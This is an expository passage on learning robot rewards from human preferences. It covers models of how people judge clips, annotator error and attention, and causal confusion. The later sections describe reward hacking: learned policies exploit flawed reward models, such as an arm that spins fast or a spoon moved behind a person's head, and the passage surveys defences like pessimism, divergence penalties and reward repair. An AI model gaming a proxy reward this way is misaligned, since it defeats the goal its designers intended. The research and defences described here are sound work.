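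## What changes when real people answer?

Most results so far come from synthetic teachers, which compare summed rewards. A person might follow the same rule but make mistakes, or might judge by a different rule.

### Mistakes, ties and skipped questions

In *B-Pref*, wrong answers from imperfect teachers often hurt training, while ties and skipped questions did not. Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an on-policy method, running each ten times per teacher, on four tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four, pressing a button and sweeping a puck into a hole. On the four-legged robot, both ties and skipped questions helped. They do not discuss how the short-sighted teacher, which gives later steps more weight, affected the results.

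If a teacher is wrong one time in ten, about twice as many answers could make up for the errors, by the earlier count of bits. But a neural network has enough weights to fit the wrong answers along with the right ones. Lee and colleagues softened the labels so that no answer counted as certain, but this helped only marginally.

Ties may help because a forced choice exaggerates small differences. Suppose the reward model gives two clips equal sums, and their true sums differ by 0.01. A perfect teacher still picks the better clip, and that label pushes the predictions apart as much as if the clip were far better. A tie would leave them unchanged. The thresholds for ties and skips rise with the agent's average return, so the teacher becomes more demanding as the agent improves.

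The short-sighted teacher can disagree with the true reward even when it makes no random errors. Suppose the point mass stays 0.5 from the target for three steps in one clip, and is 1.0, 0.6 and then 0.2 away in another. The rewards sum to −1.5 and −1.8, so a perfect teacher picks the first clip. A short-sighted teacher that counts each step half as much as the next gets weighted sums of −0.875 and −0.75, so it picks the second. A person who likes to see progress would also pick the second clip, but for a different reason.

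### Do people judge rewards or decisions?

Knox and colleagues argue that people judge how good the decisions in a clip are. They measure this by the clip's *regret*, which is the return that its actions lose compared with the best possible behaviour. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a segment $\sigma$ that runs from $s_0$ to $s_k$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{\sigma} r + V^*(s_k)\Big)$$

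where $V^*(s)$ is the best return obtainable from state $s$. The Bradley-Terry formula then uses minus the regret in place of summed reward.

Suppose the agent gets a reward of -1 for every step until it reaches its goal. Two clips start four steps from the goal and each run for two steps. The agent heads towards the goal in one clip and away from it in the other.

| | Towards the goal | Away from the goal |
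|---|---|---|
| Best return from the start | −4 | −4 |
| Reward during the clip | −2 | −2 |
| Best return from the end | −2 | −6 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The regret model predicts that they will choose the clip heading towards the goal 98% of the time, since $1/(1+e^{-4}) \approx 0.98$.

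The two models can also disagree when the reward is minus the distance to the target. In the two clips from the shaping example, the point mass either sits 0.3 from the target or moves from 1.4 away to 0.8. The clips' summed rewards are −0.9 and −3.0, so the usual model gives the idle clip an 89% chance of being preferred. But if the mass can move 0.2 per step, ignoring momentum, the idle mass could have reached the target, so its clip has a regret of 0.9. The moving mass did as well as it could, so its clip has zero regret. The regret model therefore gives the moving clip a 71% chance of being preferred.

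When actions have uncertain results, Knox and colleagues replace what happened with what the agent could have expected:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and behaving optimally afterwards. Under this definition, buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

Knox and colleagues prove that, under the regret model, unlimited answers about every pair of segments of a given length always determine which policies are best, even if the teacher never errs. They note that a segment has zero regret exactly when all its actions are optimal. The teacher ranks these segments highest, so the ranking identifies the optimal actions. The regret model also identifies the better action in the earlier gamble, where a risky action either wins a prize or loses 10. A regret-based teacher prefers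 the risky action if the prize is 11 and the safe one if it is 9.

But a person who answers this way when the prize is 11 would have to prefer a clip in which the agent loses 10 over a clip in which it plays safe. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or interface design can influence which they judge.

### What did people choose?

To test the models, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a delivery game on a 10 by 10 grid. A van earned $50 for reaching its destination and lost $50 for hitting a sheep. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, and coins and roadblocks changed the amount by $1. Participants practised driving the van, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

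They fitted each model's reward scale on part of the data and measured its cross-entropy loss on the rest. The loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret. This means they assigned typical probabilities (geometric means) of 50%, 54% and 57% to the answers people gave. Regret predicted the answers better than summed reward did, but it left much of the variation in them unexplained.

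A second test compared pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward. People still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more, with rank correlations of at least 0.3, so summed reward alone cannot explain their preferences.

The regret model also needed fewer answers than the summed-reward model. Both always led to near-optimal policies with about 180 answers or more, but the regret model did so more often with roughly 18 to 90. Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of answers solely to help the summed-reward model, which had done worse than a random policy without them. Still, the task was a small grid with explicit prices, so the results are weaker evidence about how people judge a moving robot.

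In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of robots, with each clip's total reward shown above it to help with close calls. In comparisons like the one the paper illustrates, most volunteers chose the clip with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. The paper does not report how common such comparisons were.

If people judge by regret but the learner assumes summed reward, the mismatch may do little harm. When actions have predictable results and there is no discounting, negative regret equals the summed reward plus $V^*(s_k) - V^*(s_0)$. This is potential shaping with $\Phi = V^*$, which leaves the best policy unchanged. With enough answers and episodes of fixed length, the learner could therefore infer the wrong reward and still train the right behaviour.

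### Who knows the best policy?

The regret model is harder to fit than the summed-reward model because $V^*$ depends on the reward the learner is trying to infer. Each time the fitting procedure adjusts the reward, it needs the best returns under the new one, and computing them exactly would mean solving the reinforcement learning problem again.

Knox and colleagues avoid this by preparing a collection of policies in advance. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and estimate how much of each feature every policy would accumulate from each state. They can then quickly calculate each policy's score under new weights and use the best scores to approximate $V^*$. The approximation is too low if no policy in the collection suits the reward.

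The person also has to recognise good behaviour, which is harder with an unfamiliar body. For example, someone who doesn't know how fast the point mass can brake may mistake a sensible slowdown for hesitation. *SP3O* (2026) argues against assuming that people know or can estimate how good each action is, and proposes a preference model that falls between summed reward and regret. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) instead models people as judging a clip by its reward plus the future reward they expect. It shows that an agent can infer a person's goal from these choices even if the person's expectations are wrong.

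Another option is to influence people's answers so that they fit a chosen preference model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of doing this without changing people's underlying goals in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. When they showed participants each clip's summed reward or regret, the answers closely followed the displayed quantity. Training people to use one of the models also worked, although in a follow-up the training for one model did not carry over to a new task, perhaps because participants were tired. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker effects, which were significant for some models and settings.

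Showing people regret values requires knowing the true reward, so it can't help find a hidden goal. Training people and changing the question's wording are practical, and their effects suggest that neither model describes how people always judge. A person whose goal stays the same may judge outcomes when asked one question and decisions when asked another, so experimenters should choose the question and the model together.

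### A drone designer disagrees with the reward

A hand-written reward can also poorly describe what its designer wants. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, taught a small drone to fly continuous vertical loops. Their reward formula favoured speed along a circle and penalised leaving the circle's plane or sending jerky commands. The formula's designer then compared pairs of 1.25-second clips, giving 1,000 usable answers in a session that lasted 4 hours and 43 minutes, including training.

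| | Designer chose first clip | Designer chose second clip | Designer called a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula favoured first clip | 323 | 167 | 37 |
| Formula favoured second clip | 196 | 238 | 39 |

Without the ties, the designer and the formula agreed on 561 of 924 pairs (60.7%), while guessing would give about 50%. With the ties included, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is only 0.21. For comparison, Hejna and Sadigh's pretrained agents began to do worse when fewer than 75% of a user's answers matched the true reward.

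Merk and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the formula. They argue that a viewer judges a manoeuvre as a whole, including its smoothness and timing, which are hard to express as a reward for each step. Inexperience cannot explain the disagreement, because the designer knew the task well.

But the designer could not see everything the formula measures. Merk and colleagues acknowledge that viewers cannot judge energy use or how fast the drone rotates about its axes, and that their impression depends on the camera angle. If jerky commands wear out the motors, the goal should penalize them even if the clips look the same. When the viewer and the formula disagree on such points, the formula may be right.

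Some of the disagreement may also be random error. If the designer had followed the formula but made independent mistakes on 39.3% of pairs, asking the same questions again would produce the same answers 52% of the time. A designer with a consistent but different goal would repeat far more of their answers. The study did not repeat the questions, and it had only one annotator.

The flights don't settle the matter either, because policies trained on the designer's answers, on the formula itself, and on synthetic answers based on the formula all flew the loops on a real drone. Judges who didn't know which policy was which could have compared the flights. The most likely explanation is that the formula left out some of what the designer wanted, and the designer's answers missed some of what the formula measured.

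In the study's main result, which used synthetic answers, the new method reached 88% of the score of an agent trained directly on the formula, compared with 55% for an older method. The formula determines these scores, so they measure how well each method recovered the formula, not how much the designer would have liked the flying.

### Close calls and missed differences

An even split of answers can mean that two clips are equally good, or that people failed to notice an important difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models both cases with

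$$\log\frac{P[A \succ B]}{P[B \succ A]} = \eta + \beta\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is how much better A is on careful reflection and $\beta$ is how much attention the person gives to the difference. The *default* $\eta$ is a tendency to choose one clip for other reasons, such as its position on the screen or some eye-catching movement. Both $\beta$ and $\eta$ can vary from pair to pair.

Suppose people choose A 55% of the time, so the left-hand side is about 0.2. Very different explanations fit equally well:

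| True difference $\Delta$ | Attention $\beta$ | Default $\eta$ | $\eta + \beta\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| −1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

In the last row, B is actually better. Xing proves that this ambiguity is general, since some set of defaults reproduces the observed answers exactly for any assumed rewards and levels of attention. Collecting more answers or using a larger network therefore cannot distinguish the explanations. If there are no defaults, the majority choice shows which clip in a pair is better, but not by how much.

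When people notice faults more easily in some comparisons than in others, the usual Bradley-Terry fit can rank clips in the wrong order, even if the majority is right in every comparison. In an example from Xing, clips A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C, because C's faults are easy to notice next to B but not next to A. With equal numbers of each comparison, the fit gives scores of about 0.98, 1.11 and 0, which puts B ahead of A.

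The learner needs many more answers from inattentive people, even when its estimate of their attention is accurate. The number of answers needed to tell which clip is better grows roughly as $1/(\beta\Delta)^2$, so a tenth of the attention requires about a hundred times as many answers. Choosing questions whose answers are hard to predict does not help if people cannot see the difference between the clips.

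In the proof, attention and default can differ for every pair, so extra assumptions or data can remove some of the ambiguity. For example, showing each pair in both orders would cancel a preference for the left side of the screen, but not one for flashy movement. Response times can also help. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The choices carried almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while response times carried 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Judging angles is simpler than judging a robot's behaviour, so these figures may not transfer.

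### Telling people where to look

A robot can also tell people which difference matters. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, start with a robot that has already seen some demonstrations. A person showing an arm how to carry coffee might keep the cup away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people. Their method takes the reward to be a weighted sum of known features and sorts the features into three groups:

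- For features that the demonstrations taught well, it keeps the estimated weights.
- For relevant features that they taught poorly, it discards the estimates and treats the weights as unknown.
- For features that a language model considers irrelevant, it assumes weights close to zero.

This gives an *informed prior*, a starting distribution over the weights. The program then chooses comparisons by information gain, using the earlier formula. Most of the uncertainty is about the poorly taught features, so the program tends to choose clips that differ in them.

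The robot can also explain its question, for example by saying it is uncertain about the distance to the laptop and asking the person to focus on that. The learner then assumes the answer depends only on the named feature. In Xing's terms, the explanation is meant to focus the person's attention on that feature alone.

Merker and colleagues tested the prior in two simulated scenes, in which an arm carried a utensil near a stove or a coffee cup near a laptop. Each scene had four relevant features and four distractors, and one or two of the relevant features were poorly taught. The score was the average true reward of the 20 test movements that the learned reward ranked highest, rescaled to the range of rewards in the test set. Averaged over 20 combinations of scene and poorly taught features, the informed prior beat standard active learning by 13.0% after five comparisons and 11.3% after ten.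 The largest gain was 30.8%, after four comparisons.

Suppressing only the irrelevant features helped less, so discarding misleading estimates accounted for much of the gain. The method can make things worse at first if it misclassifies a well-taught feature, because it discards a good estimate and then has to relearn it from the comparisons.

Twelve people then tried the coffee task with and without the informed prior, and with and without explanations. They answered ten comparisons about each of two poorly taught features, the distances to the laptop and to a person. The prior and the explanations each improved reward recovery by about the same amount, and using both worked best. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and lowered the average workload rating from about 25 to 17 out of 100.

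These were favourable conditions. The researchers gave the system the correct list of poorly taught features, and a program supplied the demonstrations. They also told participants to keep the cup away from the laptop and the person, so when the explanation directed someone's attention to the laptop, they only had to choose the clip in which the cup stayed further from it. The study therefore shows that explanations help people communicate a goal they have been given, but it is weaker evidence that explanations help with goals people have not put into words.

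Explanations can also become harmful as answers accumulate. In the simulations with one poorly taught feature, reward recovery with explanations peaked after a few comparisons and then declined. The answers concerned only that feature, so they gave no information about how to balance it against the others. Its estimated weight kept growing, and because the method limits the length of the weight vector, the other weights shrank.

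Suppose keeping the cup upright and avoiding the laptop should each have a weight of 0.71, which gives a weight vector of length 1. If a series of answers about the laptop raises its weight to 0.95, the weight for keeping the cup upright can be at most 0.31, because the vector's length can't exceed 1. The robot would then tilt the cup too readily to get further from the laptop. An ordinary comparison between a clip of an upright cup near the laptop and a clip of a tilted cup further away could correct this.

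Some participants noticed the same problem. One was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked balancing the features without guidance. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instructions as the robot becomes more certain about each feature. They have not tested when to widen them, or whether changing the instructions partway through would make the questions harder to follow.

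## Can a reward model predict the answers and still miss the goal?

A reward model can miss the goal even when every answer is correct. Suppose a teacher compares clips of the point mass from three policies. The better policies have learned to brake near the target, so their clips are also slower:

| Policy | Average distance to target | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Middling | 0.6 | 0.5 |
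| Clumsy | 1.2 | 0.9 |

The teacher prefers the skilled clip to the middling one and the middling clip to the clumsy one. A reward of minus the distance predicts these answers, but so does a reward of minus the speed. Further clips from the same policies would not distinguish the two rewards, so both could have a preference accuracy of 100%. A policy trained on the second reward would leave the mass at the centre of the square and get a true return of about −1,100.

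A single comparison between a slow clip far from the target and a fast clip near it would settle this case, but the data contain no such pair. The model relies on a feature that accompanies success instead of the one that determines the teacher's answers, a mistake researchers call *causal confusion*.

Training a policy can turn a small mistake of this kind into a large one. Suppose a reward model gets the distance right but adds 0.1 for every unit of speed. Speeds in the training clips differ by less than 1, so the bonus rarely changes which clip has the higher total. But if the policy finds a way to reach a speed of 30, the bonus is 3, which is more than the distance penalty anywhere in the square. The learning algorithm searches for high predicted rewards, so it tends to find states where the model's errors are large and positive.

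### The arm that learned to spin

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this failure in three simulated tasks. The first was Reacher, the reaching arm. In the second, a robot feeds a person with a spoon, and in the third, a robot scratches an itch on a person's arm. To get episodes of varying quality, they took a policy trained on the true reward and replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. A synthetic teacher then compared whole episodes.

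The largest training set contained every possible pair of 324 episodes, or 52,326 comparisons. The test set had 1,770 comparisons between 60 other episodes. After fitting a reward model, they trained a policy on it for a million steps:

| | Preference accuracy | Success, trained on reward model | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
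| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The policy trained on the reward model folded the Reacher arm and spun it. Its return under the reward model was 45.0, compared with 3.4 for the policy trained on the true reward, so the learning algorithm had not failed. Its true return was −42.7, compared with −5.6 for the other policy. In the training episodes, joint speed had a slight positive correlation with reward, and the model had learned a small bonus for it. Spinning took the speed far outside the range in those episodes. The model correctly ranked a folded arm below one that touched the target, but it had no training examples of a folded arm spinning fast.

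In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to reward a decrease in the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have used the absolute difference. The policy therefore moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

The Reacher result is striking because the target was not hidden. The reward model's inputs included the target's position and the vector from the fingertip to the target, so it mainly had to learn that the length of this vector mattered. Hejna and Sadigh's agents managed with a hidden target, but their reward model had already been trained on other targets, and their method kept collecting preferences as the policy changed.

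### Do more answers or a larger network help?

More comparisons raised the preference accuracy on both Reacher and feeding, but their effect on behaviour was less consistent:

| Comparisons | Reacher accuracy | Reacher success | Reacher true return | Feeding accuracy | Feeding success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 93.9% | 4.0% | −13.3 | 89.1% | 5.7% |
| 7,140 | 96.2% | 5.3% | −11.9 | 96.0% | 43.7% |
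| 52,326 | 96.6% | 10.0% | −42.7 | 97.6% | 60.3% |

The largest Reacher set produced the most accurate reward model but by far the lowest true return. It has 67 times as many comparisons as the smallest set but only about eight times as many episodes, all from the same mixture of expert and random actions. Adding more pairs from this mixture does little to weaken a correlation that is present throughout it.

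Tien and colleagues also removed inputs that had no effect on the true reward. In Reacher, they removed the joint angles, the joint speeds and the target's coordinates, but kept the vector to the target. Performance improved drastically, and declined as they left in more of these distracting features. Removing such inputs did not help in the feeding task, where the misleading feature was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the true reward does depend on.

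Removing inputs also requires knowing which ones are irrelevant. In one feeding set-up, the success rate fell from 97% to 4% when the reward model could not observe the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward, with the same limited observations, succeeded 99% of the time.

Larger networks gave steady improvements only on the feeding task with the largest training set. In one comparison, the larger of two networks was closer to the true reward on the training episodes (an EPIC distance of 0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on the states that the trained policies visited (0.707 against 0.598).

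Wrong answers from the teacher could also damage the policy without lowering the reward model's test accuracy. When a synthetic teacher whose errors followed the Bradley-Terry model mislabelled about 3% of the comparisons, accuracy was at least as high as with a perfect teacher, but the policies did much worse.

### Can the reward model train a new agent?

The agent that trains alongside a reward model can hide the model's faults. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, tested for this by freezing the finished reward model and training a new agent on it from scratch. They call the original agent the *sampler*, because it supplies the clips, and the new agent the *relearner*.

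In a task where a simulated cheetah learns to run, a synthetic teacher answered 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments over 50 rounds. The researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long they trained the sampler, the agent that produced the segments, up to a total of eight million steps. For each training length, they ran reward learning ten times and used each resulting reward model to train five relearners, which are new agents trained from scratch. When the sampler trained longer, its true return rose, but the relearners' true return fell.

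McKinney and colleagues found a likely explanation in the clips. With eight million steps, the sampler soon ran well, so most comparisons were between two good runs. With one million, the clips were spread more evenly from bad to good. A new agent starts out running badly, so a reward model fitted mostly to good runs may give it little useful guidance. The sampler had already passed that stage with earlier versions of the reward model.

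A second experiment used a 20 by 20 grid split into an inside and an outside room with a narrow gap between them. The true reward favoured staying inside, so the sampler rarely went outside, and a single reward network sometimes gave high rewards to cells there. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The networks made different errors in the outside room, so averaging reduced the mistakenly high rewards. Averaging would not remove an error that all five networks shared, such as a bonus for slowness when every good clip is slow.

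Relearning can succeed, as it did with Metcalf and colleagues' frozen reward models. Their system began with an exploration phase, which McKinney and colleagues left out, but the two systems also differed in other ways. On a smaller grid, extra training for the sampler also did not harm the relearners.

A user who only needs one robot to do one task can keep the sampler and discard the reward model. McKinney and colleagues argue that such a method has learned a policy, not a reward. The difference matters if someone later wants to train a robot with a different body, use a better learning algorithm or change the environment.

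### Why can a small average error allow a large loss?

A little algebra shows how the loss depends on the training data. Divide the square into 400 cells. Let $p(s)$ be the share of training steps in cell $s$, and let $d_\pi(s)$ be the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends there. The reward model's average error on the training data is

$$\varepsilon = \sum_s p(s)\,\lvert \hat r(s)-r(s)\rvert$$

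where any constant difference between the two rewards has already been subtracted. The policy weights the same errors by $d_\pi$ instead of $p$. Its average reward per step under the reward model can therefore differ from its true average by at most

$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\lvert \hat r(s)-r(s)\rvert \;\le\; C_\pi\,\varepsilon, \qquad C_\pi = \max_s \frac{d_\pi(s)}{p(s)}$$

Let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy under the reward model and $\pi^*$ the best under the true reward. Since $\hat\pi$ scores at least as well as $\pi^*$ under the reward model, its true loss per step is at most

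$$(C_{\hat\pi}+C_{\pi^*})\,\varepsilon$$

A small error limits the loss only if $C$ is also small, so the data must cover the states that each policy visits often.

Suppose one training step in 10,000 falls in a cell near the bottom right corner, where the true reward is −2.2. The model predicts +1 there and is exactly right everywhere else. Its average error is $3.2/10{,}000 = 0.00032$. A comparison of two ten-step segments contains 20 steps, so at most 0.2% of comparisons involve the cell, and preference accuracy is at least 99.8%. But the policy trained on this model drives to that cell and stays there. Its true return over 1,000 steps is about −2,200, while the best possible return is about −40. Here $C_{\hat\pi}$ is close to 10,000, so the bound allows a loss of this size.

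If the data covered all 400 cells equally, $C$ could not exceed 400, and the same average error would limit the loss to 0.26 per step. Covering the cells equally is realistic in a square but not for a complicated body, because dividing each of ten coordinates into 20 intervals gives about ten trillion cells.

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) study the case where the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the teacher makes Bradley-Terry errors. They prove that as the number of answers $n$ grows, the error of the standard fit shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ when measured along the directions in which the compared options differed. But they also prove that for any $n$ above 1, there are problems in which the policy that maximises the fitted reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1.

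A reward model can predict the answers well and still miss the goal, as an invented case shows. Option A has a true reward of 1, and options B and C have 0. The teacher compares A with B $n-1$ times but compares A with C only once. C wins that comparison 27% of the time, and when it does, the standard fit ranks C above A. The expected loss is about 0.27 however large $n$ becomes. The error in C's reward hardly affects the average error, because only one comparison in $n$ involves C.

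Zhu and colleagues fix this with *pessimism*, judging each policy by the lowest value reasonably consistent with the answers. C's reward is very uncertain after one lucky win, so the pessimistic choice is A. With adequate coverage, the loss then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

Pessimism also reduces how much the data must cover. An error that overrates an unfamiliar place no longer attracts the policy, so the comparisons mainly need to include good behaviour. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a guarantee for such partial coverage, which depends on how well the data cover a chosen target policy. But if no recorded clip goes near the top left corner, nothing in the data would lead a pessimistic learner to send the mass there.

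### Staying close to familiar behaviour

A simpler precaution is to penalise the policy for leaving familiar states. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider a reward, either hand-written or learned, that correlates with the true reward on the states a *base policy* visits and the actions it takes there. They define *reward hacking* as optimising that reward and ending up with a lower true return than the base policy had.

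To see what the correlation guarantees, measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. Let their correlation be $c$. The true reward then splits into $c$ times the learned reward and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. If a new policy gains $\hat G$ under the learned reward, its true gain $G$ satisfies

$$G \;\ge\; c\,\hat G - \sqrt{(1-c^2)\,\chi^2}$$

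The chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$, measures how much the new policy's visits differ from the base policy's. With a correlation of 0.9, a learned gain of 1.5 and a divergence of 4, the true gain is at least 0.48. If the divergence is 99 instead, the formula does not guarantee any true gain.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalizing the chi-squared divergence between the places the two policies visit, rather than the more common Kullback-Leibler divergence between their choices of action. They compare places because slightly different actions at each step can add up to a very different destination. The chi-squared divergence also grows faster when a policy goes where the base policy rarely went. If a policy spends all its time in a cell where the base policy spent one step in 100, the chi-squared divergence is 99 and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 4.6. If the base policy spent one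 step in 10,000 there, they are 9,999 and 9.2.

The penalty improved true returns in all of their tests, which included traffic control and blood glucose regulation. But when Tien and colleagues subtracted an estimated Kullback-Leibler divergence from their learned reward, the policy's behaviour got worse. They had trained the divergence-estimating network beforehand and did not update it, and the policy apparently learned to exploit that network as well.

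Even a penalty that works perfectly limits what the agent can learn. If the base policy never leaves the lower half of the square, a strong penalty keeps the mass away from both the corner with the false reward and the target.

### Asking again as the policy changes

Spreading questions over training also lets the teacher correct errors that the policy has begun to exploit. In the example at the start of this section, the teacher would soon see clips of the mass sitting still at the centre and could prefer almost any clip nearer the target.

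However, collecting more preferences did not fix Tien and colleagues' reward models in a preliminary test. The researchers ran 50 further rounds. In each round, a synthetic teacher compared ten new episodes with the old ones and with each other, and the researchers then briefly retrained both the reward model and the policy. Test accuracy remained high, but success remained poor.

It may help to compare the new behaviour with that of a *reference policy*, such as an older controller, which need not be very good. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) do this in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They start from a flawed hand-written reward $\hat r_0$ and learn a correction $g$, so that the agent trains on $\hat r_0+g$. In each round, the teacher compares runs of the current policy with runs of the reference policy.

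When $\hat r_0$ already ranks two runs correctly, an extra term in the loss keeps $g$ close to zero on both. When $\hat r_0$ ranks them wrongly, the fit could raise the preferred run's reward or lower the rejected run's. The method favours lowering, because a hacked reward usually scores some bad behaviour too highly. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks with synthetic answers, the method matched or beat every alternative and needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

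Each round of feedback can only correct errors that the policies have revealed. If the teacher marks down sitting still at the centre, the next policy might sit still somewhere else, and it could take many rounds before the model learns that stillness itself is not the goal. A real robot also has to carry out the bad behaviour before anyone can reject it.

### Giving a reason with each answer

A teacher could instead explain the answer. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, attach a short reason to each comparison, such as "because it avoids collisions". Their method, ReCouPLe, turns a clip into a vector $\phi$, and a fixed language model turns the reason into a vector $\psi$ and the task description into a vector $\theta$. The clip's reward is $\phi\cdot\theta$. The method then splits $\phi$ into a part that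 points along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

$$\phi_\parallel = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_\perp = \phi-\phi_\parallel$$

It fits the teacher's answer using only the reward from $\phi_\parallel$. The stricter of two versions also penalizes differences between the two clips' rewards from $\phi_\perp$, so that features outside the stated reason cannot explain the answer.

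In the main test, a simulated robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. During training, colour gave away the answer, because the larger cube was always red when the task was to pick it up or pull it, and always blue when the task was to push or place it. Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colours. The table shows preference accuracy after the swap for picking up the larger cube:

| Input to the reward model | One task, no reasons | Four tasks, no reasons | Four tasks, with reasons |
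|---|---|---|---|
| Positions and other numbers | 54% | 71% | 77% |
| Camera images | 17% | 53% | 96% |

An accuracy of 17% means that the single-task model was mostly following colour. Training on several tasks helped because the larger cube was red in some and blue in others. Adding reasons helped further, though not everywhere. For pulling the cube with numerical inputs, accuracy was 86% with reasons and 91% without.

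Teachers may not need to explain every answer. In a two-task version with numerical inputs, the method scored 82% on picking up the larger cube when every comparison came with a reason, and 78% when only a quarter did.

The reasons also helped on a new task. Hwang and colleagues trained a reward model on three Meta-World tasks: pushing an object, pushing it around a wall, and picking it up and placing it beyond a wall. They then tested the model on picking and placing without a wall, a task for which it had seen no comparisons. With the reasons, accuracy rose from 55% to 66%, and policies trained on the learned rewards also did better. The model still got a third of the comparisons wrong, but it was about as accurate on the training task of picking and placing beyond a wall (65%).

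Even when given a reason, the network may link it to the wrong feature of a clip. Suppose every clip near the target is slow, and the teacher always says "because it is nearer the target". The network could minimise the loss by representing slowness along the direction for "nearer the target". In the cube tests, the same reason applied to red cubes in some tasks and blue cubes in others, which ruled out colour as its meaning. The method may depend on tasks where the misleading feature varies. All the tests were simulated, and a program supplied reliable reasons. People may not know all their reasons for choosing a clip, or may leave some out.

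### Showing the model bad behaviour

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that reward models for robots are trained on too few failures, because most robot datasets keep successful demonstrations and discard the rest. They tested three reward models that score a video against a written instruction, using real robot runs that human evaluators had rated. The models agreed with the human rankings on 72–77% of pairs for pick-and-place tasks, but on only 52–62% for tasks that involved using a tool. In one video, a robot told to lift a lid without hitting a bowl hit the bowl with the lid, yet all three models gave high rewards.

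Tian and colleagues then gave one of the models examples of failure in its prompt. Written descriptions made little difference, but adding videos improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding step-by-step rewards for a failed run improved it by about 10% even on the hardest tasks. They did not train policies on the improved models, so these results do not show whether a policy could still exploit them.

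They also answer the objection that a model could report when it is uncertain. They reply that if a model has seen only successes, it is very hard to estimate how often it wrongly approves of failures. Another objection is that the models lack information about touch and force, but the human evaluators spotted the failures without it.

The kind of failure in the data matters as well as the number of failures. In the point mass example, the bad clips were fast and the good ones slow. More fast failures would strengthen the false connection between speed and failure, while a few slow failures far from the target would break it. Someone has to suspect that speed is the problem to choose those slow failures deliberately.

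Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj (2026), in *The Right Kind of Wrong*, compared four sources of failures on a real robot arm: an operator guiding the arm by hand, runs of an existing policy, videos of a person doing the task badly, and simulated failures. They adapted a general reward model with each source, then used the adapted model and a human label for success to improve a policy on three tasks. The average success rate was 40% with the original reward model and between 60% and 73% with the adapted ones. Each average covers 60 trials, enough to suggest that adaptation helps, but too few to rank the four sources reliably.

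The clearest case of confusion was in the cup-stacking task. The original reward model predicted that the task was about half done before any cup had moved, apparently because some cups were already stacked. Training the policy on this reward model lowered its success rate from 45% to 5%.

More failures did not always improve the reward model. In tests on recorded runs, adapting it with 10 policy runs per task helped as much as using 5 hand-guided runs, but using 20 policy runs made it worse than no adaptation. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues trained for longer when they had more data, so the longer training may have caused the decline.

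*RoboFailAtlas* (2026) is a much larger collection of failures. It contains 124,354 robot runs across 85 tasks, and 29,500 of the runs have detailed labels. Its reward model predicts both whether the robot finished the task and what went wrong. In five tasks, policies trained on this reward model beat policies trained only on rewards for task completion.

It is still hard to predict which reward model will train a good policy. Across 15 combinations of reward model and task, Thiruvenkadam and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between how well a model ranked recorded runs and how often the resulting policy succeeded. That correlation could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.14$). Testing the models on recorded runs was enough to identify the faulty one for stacking cups, but not to reliably pick the best of the others.
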